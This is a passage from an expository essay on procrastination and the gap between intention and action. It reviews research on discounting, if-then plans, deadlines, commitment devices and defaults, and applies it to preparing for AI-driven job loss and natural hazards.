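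The mood repair and effort explanations suggest that people avoid different jobs. Suppose the translator could either call her biggest client to ask whether it will still need human translators next year, which would take five minutes, or sort three years of invoices, which would take an afternoon. If effort puts her off, we would expect her to postpone the invoices. If she is protecting her mood, she may well sort the invoices to avoid the call. In that case, splitting the call into smaller parts would help little, because it is already short. She would need a less frightening way to ask, such as by email or with a friend in the room.

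Steel's results are only mild evidence against mood repair. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, correlated only weakly with procrastination, at 0.24, or 0.16 on scales that didn't also measure impulsiveness. But someone who is generally calm may still put off a particular phone call because they dread it.

A trial of brain stimulation gives somewhat more direct evidence. *Modulating task-outcome value to mitigate real-world procrastination via noninvasive brain stimulation* compared seven sessions of weak electrical stimulation to part of the prefrontal cortex with sham stimulation in adults with chronic procrastination. The real treatment reduced procrastination in daily life, and the effect was still present six months later. The improvement was statistically associated with valuing the outcomes of tasks more, but not with finding the tasks less unpleasant. This fits temporal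 motivation theory better than mood repair, although it doesn't show that a treatment aimed at bad feelings would fail.

### Studies of real delays

Le Bouc and Pessiglione studied delays as they happened. They asked volunteers to choose between rewards at different times and between efforts at different times, then sent them home with ten administrative forms to return within 30 days in order to get paid. Six never returned them. Among the other 37, those who discounted future effort more steeply took longer, while their discounting of future rewards made no significant difference. The same pattern appeared when people in the laboratory chose between doing a task now and doing it the next day.

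For example, suppose a task has a reward worth 10 and takes effort worth 8, so doing it now is worth 2. If tomorrow's effort feels like 6 and tomorrow's reward like 9.5, doing it tomorrow seems worth 3.5. A model in which people made this comparison every day predicted the forms' return dates better than one in which they chose a date at the start.

The model correctly predicted choices between now and tomorrow only 57% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The measure of effort discounting is also open to question, because volunteers chose between deadlines, and anyone who likes flexibility would prefer a later one. In an earlier pilot that used exact dates for the effort instead, the eight participants showed no preference for later dates and, if anything, wanted to get it over with. The pilot was too small to settle much, but people may be less tempted to postpone an appointment than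 a job they can do on any day.

Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, did find a link between procrastination and how steeply people discount future rewards. They studied 84 psychology students at New York University who had to take part in seven hours of research studies during a 109-day semester. Students who discounted future money more steeply did their hours later on average (a correlation of 0.28). The link with the day they finished was weaker and not significant, so Le Bouc and Pessiglione might have missed a similar effect because they looked only at when people returned the forms. Zhang and Ma suggest giving people rewards sooner, though they did not measure how students discounted effort. *Frontostriatal Functional Connectivity Underlies the Association between Punishment Sensitivity and Procrastination* summarises another model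 that would support this suggestion, in which people discount a task's benefits more steeply than its unpleasantness.

The disagreement may persist partly because people delay for different reasons. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, found eight patterns of work, from finishing early to rushing at the end, in records of 173 students from the same course. They then simulated students who delayed for one of three reasons. Some planned from the start to work late because the reward was distant. Some kept breaking their plans because work seemed easier when it was still in the future. Such a student planned in week 0 to start in week 2, then in week 2 planned to start in week 4. Others never chose a time because they were waiting for a more interesting study to come up.

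Students who never choose a time are drifting, and they may be very patient people. In the simulations, waiting for something interesting made sense only for students who did not discount the future, and discounting made them start sooner. Chebolu and Dayan compared the simulations with the records by eye, and more than one explanation could produce the same pattern, so they can't say why any particular student was late. But if they are broadly right, a remedy that helps one procrastinator may do nothing for another. The theories predict roughly the following, though these are not the results of trials:

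| Reason for the delay | What should help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| An ambitious plan has displaced a modest one | Setting the ambitious plan aside | Hearing how much is at stake |
| Success seems unlikely or the reward is distant | A task with a likely and early result | A vivid picture of the distant reward |
| The task brings bad feelings | A less upsetting way to do it | Shortening a task that is already short |
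| Effort seems lighter tomorrow | Less effort today | More patience about rewards |
| Something better might come up | Choosing a date and taking the best option by then | More patience |

### Cutting "prepare for AI" down to a step

In an article by the Bernstein Network, a group of neuroscience researchers, Chebolu says uncertainty also causes delay. People may not know how long a task will take, whether they can do it, or whether it will serve their goals. A task like "Prepare for AI" leaves a person uncertain about all three.

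The translator can start by choosing one danger, such as losing her work, and asking what would be different if she were prepared for it. She might answer that she could earn half her income from something other than translation. Court interpreting is one way to do that, so she needs to find out whether she could get onto a course. "Look into courses" still fails the five-question test, because it has no clear end. Emailing one college by Thursday 10 December to ask about its fees and entry requirements passes. It takes 20 minutes, she is responsible for it, and it is done when the message is in her sent folder.

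If she tries to find the best college first, she will be repeating the search for the 6.2% account. If she needs to compare courses, she can limit herself to three and choose one by a set date.

Some experimental evidence supports starting with an easy step. In *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting*, people chose whether to do mental work at times ranging from immediately to a month later, with all pay arriving after a month. Delay made the work more acceptable only when it was demanding. If the same is true of an easy first step, such as an email to a college, leaving it until next week has little appeal.

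Larger jobs need to be divided. Halpern and Saraf's *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents* (2023) works out how to do this in theory, using a model from Kleinberg and Oren's *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) in which a person completes a task in stages and gives extra weight to the current one. Early parts should be easy and later ones harder. For someone with a β of 0.8, the current stage feels 1.25 times as costly as it is, so an undivided $600 job feels like $750. If she divides it into two parts, the first should be a sixth of the work, or $100. The whole job then feels like $625 at the start (125 + 500), and the remaining $500 also feels like $625 when she reaches it.

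Halpern and Saraf didn't test this on people, and they assumed that stopping and restarting takes no extra effort. Their model describes which route a person takes through a task, but not whether she starts today. The translator's large security job would save $20 a day, so a day's delay feels like losing $16. Putting off a $100 part feels like saving $20, so she would still wait unless the parts cost $80 or less.

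With eight parts of $75, putting one off feels like saving $15, which is less than $16, so she does that part. But this works only if she can do no more than one part a day, so that missing a day delays the finish. If she can tell herself she will do two parts tomorrow, she loses nothing by skipping today. Weekly lessons already have this kind of limit.

### When small steps replace large ones

Small steps can also do harm. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest, based on what they call preliminary analysis, that a quick fix makes people more likely to do something but less likely to do the job properly. For example, someone who covers a leaking roof with a tarp has less reason to repair it this week.

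A quick fix can keep the translator from ever doing the large security job. Suppose the large job costs only $75 and she can do it in a day. Doing it today is worth $5,765 to her and doing it tomorrow is worth $5,764, so she does it today. But suppose she also has a quick fix that costs $2 and saves $6 a day until the large job replaces it. Doing the quick fix today and the large job tomorrow is worth $5,766.80, so she chooses that. The next day, putting off the large job loses only $14 of protection, which feels like $11.20, and still brings $15 of relief, so she puts it off again. She never does it, and over the year she gains $2,188 instead of $7,225.

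This is arithmetic, not an experiment, and it assumes she was only just willing to do the large job. When that job cost $600, she was going to put it off anyway, so a $2 fix would have been a clear gain. Small steps therefore seem best for people who would otherwise do nothing, and riskier for people who are about to do something substantial. Paton and Johnston warn that people with a radio and some tinned food may overestimate how ready they are, which suggests that the danger is real but doesn't show how common it is.

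A small step is probably less likely to make someone relax about the larger one if it offers no protection by itself. Emailing a college doesn't make the translator's income any safer, so it gives her no reason to relax about retraining, unless she starts to count emails as preparation. She can guard against that by deciding now that the emails are meant to get her a place on a course, and by what date. If she has written to five colleges by 1 March but hasn't enrolled at any, she is using the emails to put off retraining.

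## Carrying out an intention

The translator sincerely intends to take a first step, which is to email one college by Thursday 10 December. People often intend something just as sincerely and never do it. Psychologists and economists have measured how often this happens, and their results vary widely with the kind of action and how they ask.

### How often people do what they intend

A review covering 422 studies, cited in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016), found an average correlation of 0.53 between the intentions people reported and what they later did. A correlation of that size accounts for 28% of the variation in behaviour (McDermott, 2016), which is a lot for a few questions on a form. But it probably overstates the effect of intentions. Someone who has gone running for years may intend to run next week and then do so, even if the intention had little effect.

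A better test is to change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes too. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. The treatment would have moved a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 75th for intention, but only to about the 64th for behaviour. Counting how many people say they will prepare is therefore likely to overestimate what a campaign has achieved.

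Sheeran and Webb conclude that people act on about half of their intentions. Much of the evidence for this estimate concerns health behaviors, such as exercising or taking medicine, which people have a chance to do every day. People seem to act on a much smaller share of their intentions to prepare for a disaster.

### A panel of German households

*The intention-behavior gap in climate change adaptation* (Osberghaus, Botzen and Kesternich, 2025) compares German households' plans to protect themselves against floods and heat with what the same households reported years later. It uses surveys from 2012, 2014 and 2020, and covers 5,194 households that answered at least twice and had not moved in between. The person in charge of each household's finances said which of ten protective measures the household had taken and, in the first two surveys, which ones it planned to take soon.

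For every measure, most of the households that planned it had not done it by the time they answered again:

| Measure | Households that planned it | Share of them that did it | Share that did it without having planned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-resistant flooring | 30 | 30% | 13% |
| Sewer backflow preventer | 132 | 25% | 11% |
| Moving valuables upstairs | 72 | 24% | 7% |
| Fan | 208 | 21% | 7% |
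| Water barriers in the basement | 62 | 21% | 3% |
| Water-resistant indoor paint | 37 | 16% | 2% |
| Water-resistant outdoor paint | 45 | 16% | 9% |
| Heat-protection film on windows | 208 | 8% | 2% |
| Air conditioning | 252 | 6% | 1% |
| Green roof | 25 | 4% | 0.4% |

(For fans, the paper gives 24%, but its counts come to 21%.) Overall, households carried out 24.8% of their flood plans and 12.8% of their heat plans. Some did something else instead, such as laying new flooring when they had planned a basement barrier. If these substitutes count as success, the figures rise to 37.3% and 19.0%.

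Depending on the measure, between 80% and 98% of the households that adopted it had not mentioned any plan to do so in the previous survey. Osberghaus and colleagues therefore warn against using stated intentions to predict what people will do. The warning is fair for predicting how many households will act, but the last two columns suggest that plans help predict which ones will. Leaving aside green roofs, which only one household built after planning to, households with a plan were roughly two to seven times as likely to act as households without one. They made up a small share of adopters because so few households had plans. Germans who planned to buy an air conditioner, for example, were much more likely to get one than those who didn't, but they were still very unlikely to do so.

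It is hard to predict which households will carry out their plans. Households that had suffered flood damage or thought a flood likely were more likely to carry out their flood plans. Self-efficacy made no detectable difference, which seems to count against the idea that people mainly need to feel capable. But the survey asked about control over life in general, with statements such as "I often feel helpless in coping with life's problems", and only in 2020. Someone can feel in control of life without knowing how to fit a backflow preventer. Money mattered for some heat measures. Richer households were no more likely to plan air conditioning or window film, but they were more likely to install them, so some of the other households may have dropped their plans after learning the price.

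### What the years between surveys do to the figures

Two to eight years passed between a household's plan and the survey that checked it, and a longer gap gave people more time to act. A household that planned a basement barrier "in the near future" in 2014 and built it in 2019 counts as a success, although it went five years without protection. Households carried out plans from 2014, which had six years before the next survey, more often than plans from 2012, which had two. A survey after six months might have found even fewer completed plans.

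A long gap between surveys also means that some plans are missed. Someone who decided in 2016 to lay waterproof flooring and did it that summer would appear in the data as having acted without a plan, so the share of measures recorded as unplanned must be too high. A couple who learn that the city is building a flood wall may sensibly drop their plan for a barrier of their own, but the survey would record this as a failure to act.

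A shorter study in Vietnam suggests that time isn't the main problem. Luu, Thieken and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and influential factors of behaviour and intention*, interviewed 401 people in flood-prone villages in October 2023 and 381 of them again in April 2024. By then, 3.8% of those who had said they would probably or definitely get new equipment, such as a boat or life jackets, had done so, as had 8.3% of those who had said the same about making changes to their houses. People without such intentions acted at about the same rates. But floods in the area come between May and October, so the study covered the months when preparation could most easily wait. People with stronger intentions were more likely to change their houses. Five of the 19 who had said they definitely would had done so, compared with two of the 65 who had said they probably would.

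German households that had recently been flooded carried out far more of their plans. Osberghaus and colleagues report that 227 such households, studied by Bubeck and colleagues (2020), carried out 79% of their plans for expensive measures, 44% for medium-cost ones and 60% for cheap ones. The 79% is a rough figure because only 7 to 12 households had planned any particular expensive measure. Both teams suggest that people follow through more on costly projects because they have to think them through before saying they will do them. Results from the larger panel give this explanation little support. Households there carried out 24% of their plans for cheap flood measures, 25% for medium-cost ones and 22% for expensive ones, and they were less likely to follow through on air conditioning than on fans. Recent damage seems a better explanation for the difference between the two panels.

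These figures help estimate the chance that the homeowner with the unstable slope would act on bad news. Waiting for the geologist is the better choice only if that chance is above about 63%. If it is 25%, as for flood plans in the larger panel, waiting costs about $42,000 on average, compared with $30,000 for building the wall at once. If it is 79%, waiting costs about $25,000. A geologist's report that the slope is moving is probably more like a recent flood than a survey question, so the true chance may be closer to 79%, but the homeowner would need some reason to believe this before relying on it.

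### Regret at having prepared for nothing

Osberghaus and colleagues also suggest that some people abandon their plans because they are afraid of wasting money if no flood comes. They compared how satisfied people were with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, after allowing for income, age and other differences. People who had carried out a flood plan and then suffered no flood damage were 0.63 points less satisfied than undamaged people who had not carried one out. People who had carried out a plan and did suffer damage were the most satisfied, about 0.26 points above the undamaged people who had not carried one out.

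If people foresee this, they may hesitate to spend the money, but the evidence is thin. The 0.63-point difference was significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. Nobody asked these people whether they regretted anything, and their feelings afterwards don't show what they expected beforehand. The comparison group also included many people who had never planned to do anything.

Sheeran and Webb cite several studies in which people who expected to regret not acting were more likely to carry out their intentions. So expected regret may encourage or discourage action, depending on which mistake a person imagines. The translator might picture herself in 2030 with no clients and no other skill, or with plenty of clients and an expensive certificate she hasn't used. The second possibility would put her off less if she would enjoy the course or could use it anyway. Osberghaus and colleagues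 similarly recommend stressing the benefits of protecting a house that don't depend on a disaster, such as a higher property value.

### Signing a petition about AI

No comparable panel has followed people's preparations for AI. The closest equivalent is a study of a much smaller act, signing a petition. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They offered everyone the chance to sign one of three Change.org petitions, which asked politicians to promote automation and AI, to protect workers from them, or to strike a balance. Almost 43% of people chose an answer beginning "Yes, I will sign the petition". Only 320 people, about 3% of the sample, signed, which is roughly one in 15 of those who had said they would.

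Some of this drop comes from the study's design. The researchers wanted to put the link to the petition beside the question, but the polling company didn't allow it. People first had to answer four more pages of questions, on topics such as income and technology use, and the link came on the final screen. By then they had finished a paid survey of about 15 minutes, and signing meant going to another website for no pay. Signing was also public, whereas the survey was anonymous. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that people would worry less about being identified, but some may still have been unwilling to give their names.

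Among people who had read no political statement beforehand, about a quarter of those willing to sign chose the petition in favour of AI, but it received only 12% of the real signatures. The balanced petition's share rose from about a third to 52%. Extra effort can't be the whole explanation, because if it had put everyone off equally, the mix of petitions would have stayed about the same. Supporters of AI were apparently less committed to their answer, or less keen to be seen giving it.

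People probably didn't change their minds in the usual sense, since they had only a few minutes and learned nothing new about AI. More likely, many had never formed much of an intention. Ticking "yes" takes no effort and feels helpful, and people were deciding about something they had not been thinking of doing. The study can't show how much each explanation contributed. Researchers could find out by letting some people sign with a single click beside the question and sending others to the last screen.

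Signing a petition isn't the same as preparing for a risk, and a 3% signing rate is not negligible for a political act. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the whole population of the United States would produce 6.8 million signatures. But "I will sign" is a more definite promise than most polls about AI ask for. If only one in 15 people who promise to sign do so, when signing takes a minute or two, then a poll in which most people say they are worried about AI is a very poor guide to how many will do anything about it.

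### Where intentions get lost

People can lose a real intention in several ordinary ways, the simplest of which is forgetting. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of only five seconds. When the researchers divided participants' attention, 24% forgot. The translator has to remember the email for days while dealing with deadlines, messages and family dinners.

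She may also remember it at the wrong moment, such as on the bus, and fail to notice the right one. Sheeran and Webb say people are more likely to miss an opportunity when it is short or rare, or when they haven't decided how to act. Or she may sit down to write and have second thoughts, because the message suddenly feels like admitting that her career is over. Worry can have this effect even on people with strong intentions. In one study of such people, those who felt worried about an upcoming psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it.

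According to Sheeran and Webb, the best sign that someone will act is a stable intention, one that is much the same when researchers ask about it again later. They think this explains why people are more likely to follow through on something they want themselves than on something others expect of them. It would also explain the petition, since an intention formed five minutes ago hasn't had time to become stable.

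### If-then plans

An if-then plan is meant to guard against forgetting, missed opportunities and second thoughts. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer developed the idea in the 1990s under the name "implementation intention". The person picks a cue and a response and links them in a sentence of the form "If X happens, then I will do Y." *Setting One's Mind on Action* (Gollwitzer, 2015) gives the example of a writer who plans to continue a manuscript whenever she sits down at her computer.

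The plan seems to work in two ways. Thinking about the cue in advance makes it come to mind more easily, so the person is more likely to notice it when it appears. Because she has already linked the cue to a response, she also doesn't have to decide again what to do. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe this as letting the situation control when the action starts. Sheeran and Webb compare the result to a habit, but one formed by a single decision instead of many repetitions.

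A good plan for the translator would be:

*If I sit down at my desk with my coffee on Monday morning, then I will write to the college and ask about fees and entry requirements before I open any client's work.*

A bad one would be:

*If I have some free time next week, then I will look into retraining.*

The bad plan also has an "if" and a "then", but both are too vague to act on. Free time has no recognisable start, and a busy person can always conclude that she hasn't had any. Even if she gets a free hour, she still has to decide how to "look into retraining". By contrast, she sits down with coffee every working day, whether or not she feels ready, and can send the email without making any further choices. If she expects to lose her nerve, she can write a second plan for that, such as "If I want to close the page, then I will send two sentences and leave the rest for later."

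These plans did very well in experiments. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006), a meta-analysis of 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants, found that they improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. Most of the comparison groups had the same goals without the plans, so the improvement was beyond what wanting to act achieved. By 2024, psychologists had combined 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. The effects were larger when people used the if-then format, rehearsed the plan, and were already highly motivated. The result for motivation fits the theory that a plan can only help people act on intentions they already have.

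### Smaller effects outside the laboratory

Effects have been smaller in everyday settings. Milkman and colleagues (2011) studied employees of a large American company that offered free flu vaccinations at work. Some received a reminder with a space to write down the date and time they planned to go. About 37% of them were vaccinated, compared with 33% of those who got an ordinary reminder. By a standard conversion, an effect of 0.65 would have raised the rate from 33% to about 62%. The effect may have been smaller partly because employees could leave the space blank, so the study measured the effect of inviting people to plan, which is weaker than the effect of planning.

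Planning didn't help people exercise more in another study, *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2018). The researchers asked some members of a private gym to choose the days and times when they would exercise over the next two weeks, and asked others to record when they had exercised over the previous two. The study included 877 people, enough to detect a fairly small benefit, but found none. Most members took the planning seriously and thought it was useful. Carrera and colleagues note that earlier successes outside the laboratory mostly involved actions that people take once, such as getting vaccinated or voting, whereas going to the gym has to be repeated. If that is the reason, an if-then plan should help more with buying water containers than with replacing the water every year. However, a calendar of gym visits is not quite an if-then plan,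 because it names times without linking them to a particular cue.

Research on nudges (small changes to how people receive a choice or a reminder) also gives reason to expect if-then plans to work less well in practice than in published studies. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published academic experiments on nudges with all 126 trials that two American "nudge units" had run for government agencies, covering about 23 million people. Nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic papers and 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, since journals are more likely to print small studies that find large effects. Most of these nudges were not if-then plans, so the size of the gap may differ for if-then plans. But many tests of if-then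 plans were also small, so selective publication has probably inflated their average effect at least somewhat.

### The evidence closest to preparedness

Trials of if-then plans for disaster preparedness seem to be very rare. Researchers have mostly studied who follows through on preparing, without testing ways to help people do so. In *Research on household emergency supplies storage from the theory of planned behavior*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 486 urban households in China about storing food, water and masks. Intentions were more closely related to storing supplies among people who trusted their local institutions and had strong ties with their neighbours. The researchers asked about intentions and supplies at the same time, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had carried out an earlier intention.

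Computer security, which matters for AI misuse, provides better evidence. In *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, Zou, Le and colleagues (2024) told 1,386 people about real data breaches that had exposed their passwords and recommended changing those passwords. Some people also got a warning about what criminals could do with the password, some got instructions for changing it, and some got both. Compared with the plain recommendation, the warning alone made people more likely to say they would change the password, but only the warning and instructions together made them significantly more likely to report later that they had. The effects were small, and the three versions did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that instructions turn an intention into action.

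Some people had good reasons for doing nothing, such as finding that they no longer had an account with the site. Others could not remember their old password. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier study of actual password records, which found that 33% of people with an account on a breached site changed their password, and only 13% did so within three months. They also describe an experiment by Story and colleagues on secure mobile payments, which did test if-then plans. A week later, the plans had helped people carry out their intention to use the payments. This may be the closest thing to a direct test on preparation for AI misuse, although a week is short and paying by phone is easy.

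An if-then plan takes a minute to write, so the translator should write one even if it adds only a few percentage points to her chance of sending the email. But it would be a mistake to rely on one for anything large. For a homeowner with a 25% chance of building the wall after bad news, a plan would raise that chance to about 29% if the gain matched the one for flu vaccinations, and to about 52% if it had the full effect found in the laboratory. Both are below the 63% needed to justify waiting, so the homeowner needs an arrangement that penalizes or prevents delay, such as a signed contract with the builder.

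## Deadlines, commitments, defaults and upkeep

A signed contract with the builder helps the homeowner because the owner only has to decide once. Without it, the owner can put off building the wall every day. Deadlines, commitment devices and defaults are all ways to remove that daily chance to delay. Deadlines are the most familiar of the three, but the best-known evidence for them was discredited in 2026.

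### Deadlines

The owner of the gas valve would have acted at once if her next chance had been at least 55 days away. A deadline is supposed to have a similar effect on a job that people could otherwise do on any day. For more than 20 years, the standard evidence for this was *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). It reported an experiment in which 60 students had three weeks to proofread three texts. Some had weekly deadlines, some chose their own, and some had only the final date. The students with weekly deadlines supposedly found an average of 136 errors, compared with 71 for those with only the final date.

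None of this counts as evidence any more, because the journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). Days earlier, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson had published *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), an analysis of data files that Ariely sent to another researcher in 2006. Of the 20 students with only a final deadline, 18 exactly matched another student's score on each of the three texts. In a second post, the three found that someone had changed the final grades of 13 people in the paper's other main study. They concluded that the data in both studies had signs of tampering too strong to explain innocently. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, accepted that the results were false and asked for the retraction. Ariely said that he could not answer the questions from his surviving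 records.

*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2025), a careful attempt by Hyndman and Bisin to repeat the proofreading experiment, also failed to reproduce its results. They recruited 124 people and fined them $2 for each day a text was late. About nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines did so, but the three groups did not differ significantly in errors found, days late or money earned. Fewer than half of the participants handed in all three texts.

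The same two economists had earlier run a different test with students at New York University. In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (2019), Bisin and Hyndman paid students to put lists of 150 or 200 words in alphabetical order, which usually took less than an hour. Some students could do one list within a week for $20, and others could do up to three lists within two weeks for $15 each. A student who missed a deadline could no longer earn the money for that list. The students completed these shares of their lists:

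| | Students could set their own deadlines | Researchers set the deadlines | Final date only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list in a week | 57.1% | not tested | 45.6% |
| Three lists in two weeks | 36.8% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. In the second row, students who could set deadlines did significantly worse than those with only a final date.

Yet many students wanted deadlines. When they had three lists to do, between 33% and 62% set an early deadline for the first, depending on when the session took place and how long the lists were. They don't seem to have wanted the deadlines as reminders. In a later session, nobody would pay $3 for a daily reminder, a quarter turned down free ones, and students who had the option of reminders set more deadlines than those who did not.

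Bisin and Hyndman think the students were overconfident. On average, the students put their chance of finishing all three lists at more than 80%. Many then started close to the deadline, and the software rejected any list that contained a mistake but didn't show where the mistake was. Students who began a few hours before a deadline had less than a 50% chance of finishing, while those who began at least a week before had at least a 70% chance. Failure also discouraged them. Of those who gave up on the first list, 92% never tried the second.

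The deadlines got people to work earlier. When each of the first two imposed deadlines arrived, students who faced it had finished at least as many lists as students with only a final date. But the students with only a final date kept finishing lists afterwards, while those who had missed an imposed deadline could not go back and finish. Most preparation can still be done late, as when a family that misses Saturday fills its water containers on Sunday. A deadline that allows late work should do less harm, but deadlines of that kind did no detectable good in the proofreading experiment. Hyndman and Bisin also describe a 2011 experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham, in which people earned $95 for studying 75 hours in five weeks. About 40% of those with weekly deadlines succeeded, compared with more than 60% of those without.

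So a plan still needs a date, but writing the date down probably won't get the job done. A date seems more promising when missing it has a consequence the person did not invent, such as waiting a year for the next course to start. This is an inference from the 55-day result, not a finding from a trial. A deadline should also leave time to fail once and try again.

### Commitment devices

A commitment device is an arrangement made now that penalizes later delay or makes it impossible. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed one with a bank in the Philippines, a savings account that clients could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006). The account had no other advantage over an ordinary one, so clients' only reason to open it was to restrict their own access to the money.

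The researchers offered the account to 710 people chosen at random from 1,777 current and former clients, and 202 of the 710 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group. Most people offered the account had turned it down, so it must have made a large difference to some who accepted.

The reasons the other 508 declined are harder to determine. In a survey a month before the offer, the researchers had asked people to choose between hypothetical payments at different dates. Women whose answers suggested present bias were more likely to open the account than other women, many of whom may have had no use for a lock. But a naive person would also decline, because she expects to save the money anyway, and someone with an unsteady income might decline because she could need the money next month.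 The take-up rate doesn't show how many people declined for each reason.

People can also choose a commitment that is too weak. Suppose the owner of the gas valve promises a friend that she will pay a fine on Friday evening if she hasn't had the valve fitted by then. Her β on Friday will be 0.8, which makes waiting one more day worth about $118 to her, so a fine of $120 would be just enough. But suppose she thinks her β will be 0.9. She then expects a day's delay to be worth only about $58, so she sets the fine at $60. On Friday she pays it and puts off the valve. She would have been better off without the promise, because she has lost $60 and has no more reason to act on Saturday than before.

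Something similar seems to have happened with a later savings account in the Philippines. *When Commitment Fails* describes an experiment by Anett John in which clients agreed to pay in regular instalments and chose their own penalty for stopping. Bank savings rose a great deal on average, but 55% of the clients broke the agreement and paid the penalty. Bisin and Hyndman cite the experiment as evidence that partially naive people tend to pick weak commitments and then fail to keep them.

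Commitment devices therefore suit people who know from experience that they put off this kind of job, and the penalty should be larger than seems necessary. They do not suit a household that may need the money, so emergency savings should stay in an account that allows withdrawals in an emergency.

### Defaults and advance commitments

Few people seek out a commitment device, but everyone has a default, which is whatever happens if they do nothing. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company where new employees had to fill in a form to join the retirement plan. The company then changed the default, putting 3% of new employees' pay into the plan unless they opted out. Of the employees hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before.

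The two groups probably procrastinated about equally, but people who put off the form now got a pension instead of going without one, as they had under the old rule. However, many also stayed at 3%, including some who would probably have saved more if they had needed to pick a figure.

Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi (2004) tried to solve that problem with a plan called Save More Tomorrow. Employees agree in advance to save a larger share of their pay each time they get a raise, so their take-home pay doesn't fall. They can leave whenever they like. In the first trial, a financial adviser offered the plan to 207 employees who had just refused to save more straight away. Of these, 78% joined, and 80% of those who joined stayed through four raises. Participants' average savings rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. The trial had no randomly chosen comparison group, so it can't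 show how much they would have saved without the plan.

The model of present bias explains why people who refuse to save now will agree to save later, and it helps in designing such agreements. If the owner of the gas valve can sign a contract today and have the valve fitted and paid for a month later, she can postpone only the trouble of signing. A day of protection is worth $2.19 to her, and putting off a small task feels like avoiding a fifth of the trouble, so she signs today if she would pay less than about $11 to avoid that trouble altogether. If she first has to compare three firms and find the house plans, she would pay more than that to avoid it, and she will put off the contract just as she put off the valve.

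### Where the extra savings went

Automatic enrolment and automatic increases spread widely because of results like these, but their long-run effects turned out to be much smaller. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied nine American firms that introduced one or both policies between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before it. Using people's first year in the job, as early research suggests, they estimated that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income on average. When they followed people for five years and, for those who left the firm, counted only the savings they kept, the estimate was 0.6%. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6%, automatic increases on top of it added 0.2%, and introducing both together added 0.8%.

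People without the policies caught up, which accounts for part of the missing gain. Employees who had to sign up for themselves often did so later, and they raised their contributions faster than those enrolled by default. The first-year results therefore overstated the policies' effect. At one firm, the 5% default even seems to have held back some people who would otherwise have chosen a higher rate.

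Many people also opted out of the increases. In a sample of 21 firms, Choi and colleagues found that 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Earlier research on a smaller sample had suggested that about 85% would accept them, but it had mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due.

The rest of the gain disappeared when people changed jobs, which Americans do often. At firms whose automatic plans are run by the investment company Vanguard, 52% of new employees had left within three years. Those who leave early may lose some of the money their employer has contributed, and at the next firm they start again at the lowest rate. Across the firms in the study, people also withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash when they left. Nearly all the money in accounts below $1,000 was paid out, partly because employers could close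 these accounts and post the owner a cheque.

The sample of nine firms is small, and Vanguard's figures show about 63% of people accepting the first increase. But even when Choi and colleagues adjusted their results to match those figures, enrolment and increases together added only 1.1% of income. Three of the same researchers, Beshears, Choi and Laibson, had also found a modest gain in an earlier paper, *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment* (2018). Eight years after people were hired, automatic enrolment had raised their balances by 4–5% of their first year's pay, roughly what 0.6% a year adds up to.

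A small gain for almost no effort may still be worthwhile. But the study suggests that defaults help most when people would never have acted on their own, and that the effects last only if they are hard to undo and survive a change in circumstances. A gas shut-off valve fitted by the builder in every new house does well on both counts, since hardly anyone will remove it. A yearly delivery of drinking water does worse, because it may stop when the family moves.

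### Why finished preparations lapse

Even people who prepare without a default tend to let their preparations lapse. This is clearest in flood insurance, because it has to be renewed every year. Justin Gallagher (2014) found that the number of policies in American communities hit by large floods rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then fell steadily until the effect was gone after about nine years. Policies also rose, by about a third as much, in places that had not flooded but shared a television market with places that had. Residents there had seen pictures of the flooding but had learned little about their own land.

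Using the records of the whole national flood insurance programme from 2001 to 2009, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and colleagues (2012) found that the median new policy lasted only two to four years, and not much longer where the danger was greater. Some of these owners had sold the house, but people usually stay in a home longer than that. In its review of earlier research, *InsurAgent* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that the effect of living through a flood typically fades within a few years. It also cites an official estimate that the national programme covers just 18% of properties in the zones with the highest flood risk.

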